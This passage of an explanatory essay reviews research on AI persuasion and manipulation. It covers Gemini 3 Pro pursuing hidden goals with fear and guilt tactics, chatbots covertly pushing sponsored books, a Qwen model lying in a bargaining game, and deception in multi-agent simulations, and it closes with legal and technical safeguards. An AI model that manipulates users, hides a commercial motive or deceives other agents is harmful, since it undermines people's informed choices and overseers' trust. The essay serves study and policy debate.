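A persuader may partly make up for lacking a model of its target by making more claims. If it makes 37, it has a good chance of including the one that matters to its listener, even if it can't tell which one that is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this among several possible explanations for their results. If this explanation is right, knowing the target should help most when a message has to be short, or when saying more would spoil the case, as mentioning the trains would have done with Omar.

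A detailed model of the individual seems to add little to the danger from a fluent, well-informed persuader when the subject is political opinions. It may add more when the target is in trouble. A persuader that knew about someone's gambling debts could gain much more than one that knew their age and how they vote, but researchers could hardly test this ethically.

The effects on opinion also faded. When the 2026 team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. A single conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect, though many people talk to chatbots every day.

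### Tests of harmful manipulation

Political persuasion experiments measure changes in opinion, whether or not the persuader used fair means. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure both the means and the effect. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. In their terms, such influence does "process harm" even if it fails, and "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

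The nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to the same model with the same hidden goal, but it was not told to use those tactics and was told not to deceive people. A third group read cards with one-sided information.

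In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. But the two versions changed people's views and actions about equally often, and both usually did better than the cards. In the investment and health studies, the manipulative version did better on some measures. The number of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will work, but a company that cares about process harm still has reason to count them.

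Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so findings from one country may not apply to another. The researchers kept the stakes low and used invented supplements and funds because they could not ethically cause real losses. Conversations with simulated participants contained more manipulative tactics than those with real participants, which suggests that tests without people can give a misleading picture of how a model behaves.

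Shopping offers a clearer case of a chatbot working against its user. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to label internally as sponsored, so a sponsored book was no more likely than any other to suit the reader. The study used five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

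| How the system promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

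People who noticed no promotion count as zero in the last column. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still did much better than the search page, and few people noticed the promotion.

This is plainly manipulation by Klenk's definition, since the chatbot recommended books without regard to whether they suited the reader. The harm is less clear, because readers were about as likely to keep their book instead of taking a dollar whether or not the chatbot had promoted it. When they learned about the promotion, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

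### When the target is another agent

Agents can mislead one another in the same ways, as the Qwen model did when it lied about its hand in the coin-dividing game.

An agent may need to model what others believe about it in order to deceive them. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), the red team's players hide their allegiance from the blue team. An action may give a red player away only if a blue player knows what the red player can see. To judge whether the action is safe, the red player has to consider what the blue player believes the red player knows.

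Agents can learn to hide information without being rewarded specifically for hiding it. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated agents that maximized only their own reward made their actions less informative, or misleading, because they predicted what the other side would infer. A buyer might similarly feign indifference to something she badly wants so that the seller asks for a lower price. The agents observing these actions learned to give less weight to what they saw.

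Such scepticism works only if the receiver models the sender deeply enough. According to *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), an agent with a shallower theory of mind can't correctly infer the intentions of one that reasons more deeply. The shallower agent can still protect itself by treating behaviour that fits none of its expectations as a warning.

Too much suspicion also harms an agent. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overcautious agents saw trickery in honest partners and lost rewards as a result. Sarkadi and Panisson's sceptical interrogator has the same problem. It believes an answer only if its trust in the speaker is at least 0.75, so it ignores an honest partner it trusts at 0.7.

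Agents can share the work of checking for deception. In *The evolution of deception* (2021), Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents that contribute knowledge to a common pool. Five agents play at a time. Each contributor gives up 1 point, and the game triples the total and divides it equally among the five. If everyone contributes, each agent ends up with 2 points. If one agent only pretends to contribute, it ends up with 2.4 points and the others with 1.4 each, before any penalties or taxes. Ordinary punishment misses the pretender because the pretender looks like a contributor.

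Sarkadi and colleagues added agents that give up some of their own payoff to investigate others and punish those they catch. Cooperation recovered when agents investigated both open and disguised free-riding case by case, without a central authority. But investigators may then face better liars. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* later simulated deceivers and investigators, and found that deception caused higher levels of theory of mind to emerge.

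These simulations show how deception can arise and spread. But their designers chose the possible strategies and costs, so we can't use the results to estimate how often language-model agents would deceive one another in a real market.

### The same ability in teaching and care

A teacher has to know what a pupil misunderstands, and a nurse has to know what a patient fears. Grace needed a model of Harold's false belief to help him find his lunch. Software that couldn't model other minds would be worse at giving this kind of help, so the case for restricting how an agent uses this ability is stronger than the case for removing it.

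Some philosophers defend manipulation in certain cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision may be supporting her autonomy. Many people would still prefer that the friend find an honest way to do it, which suggests that manipulation counts against an action even when the action is right overall. Cohen disagrees that manipulation is typically bad, because he counts as manipulation the small, tactful influences that put people at ease.

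Deceptive characters can also be useful in education. Dias, Aylett and Paiva (2013) gave agents a two-level theory of mind for a deception game meant to teach children about other cultures. Their results were consistent with the idea that the second level makes agents better at deceiving. Unlike Omar, who had no reason to think he was in a game, children who play such a game know that it involves deception.

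Persuasion can also serve a good cause. In the 2026 experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. The model had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, which is fair if the explanation is true. But participants in the opinion experiments could barely tell which persuaders made inaccurate claims, so they depended on the developer to keep the model accurate.

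### Safeguards and what they miss

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans two kinds of manipulative AI system. The first uses subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" whose purpose or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The second exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. In both cases, the ban applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

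Akbulut and colleagues point out that a test based on significant harm misses manipulation that does little damage to each person, even if the damage adds up across society. The chatbot that pushed sponsored books would probably escape the ban, since its users lost very little. Omar might have a case if the trains made him ill, but a few bad nights would hardly be enough. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines also allow lawful persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

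AI companies can test for process harm before they release a model. Google DeepMind included manipulation tests in its model card and safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, and other developers mention manipulation or related risks in similar documents. These practices bind only the companies that adopt them. The small Llama model that became as persuasive as GPT-4o has openly available weights, so anyone could modify it in the same way without the developer's consent.

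Disclosure had little effect in the shopping experiment. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without warnings and labels and 55.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who read a label learn that the chatbot has a motive, but they still don't know what it left out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

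Limits on personal data would prevent a persuader from looking up someone's debts or illnesses, which is a good reason to have them. They would probably do little to reduce political persuasion, where personal information added less than half a point on average. They also can't stop a chatbot from learning about people during the conversation, as the letting agency's chatbot did from Omar's questions. Limits on the length and speed of replies would reduce persuasion more, judging by the experiment with debaters, but they would also make the chatbot less useful to anyone who wants a long answer.

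Omar could instead have his own assistant that models the sender's motives. It would notice that the agency gains from his signature, consider what an honest adviser would have mentioned, and suggest that he check for changes to the railway. PsychSim's agents assess motives in a simpler way, by considering whether a sender benefits from being believed. Omar's assistant would have to avoid treating every helpful answer as a trick. A chatbot that could predict the assistant's questions might also prepare answers that satisfy it.
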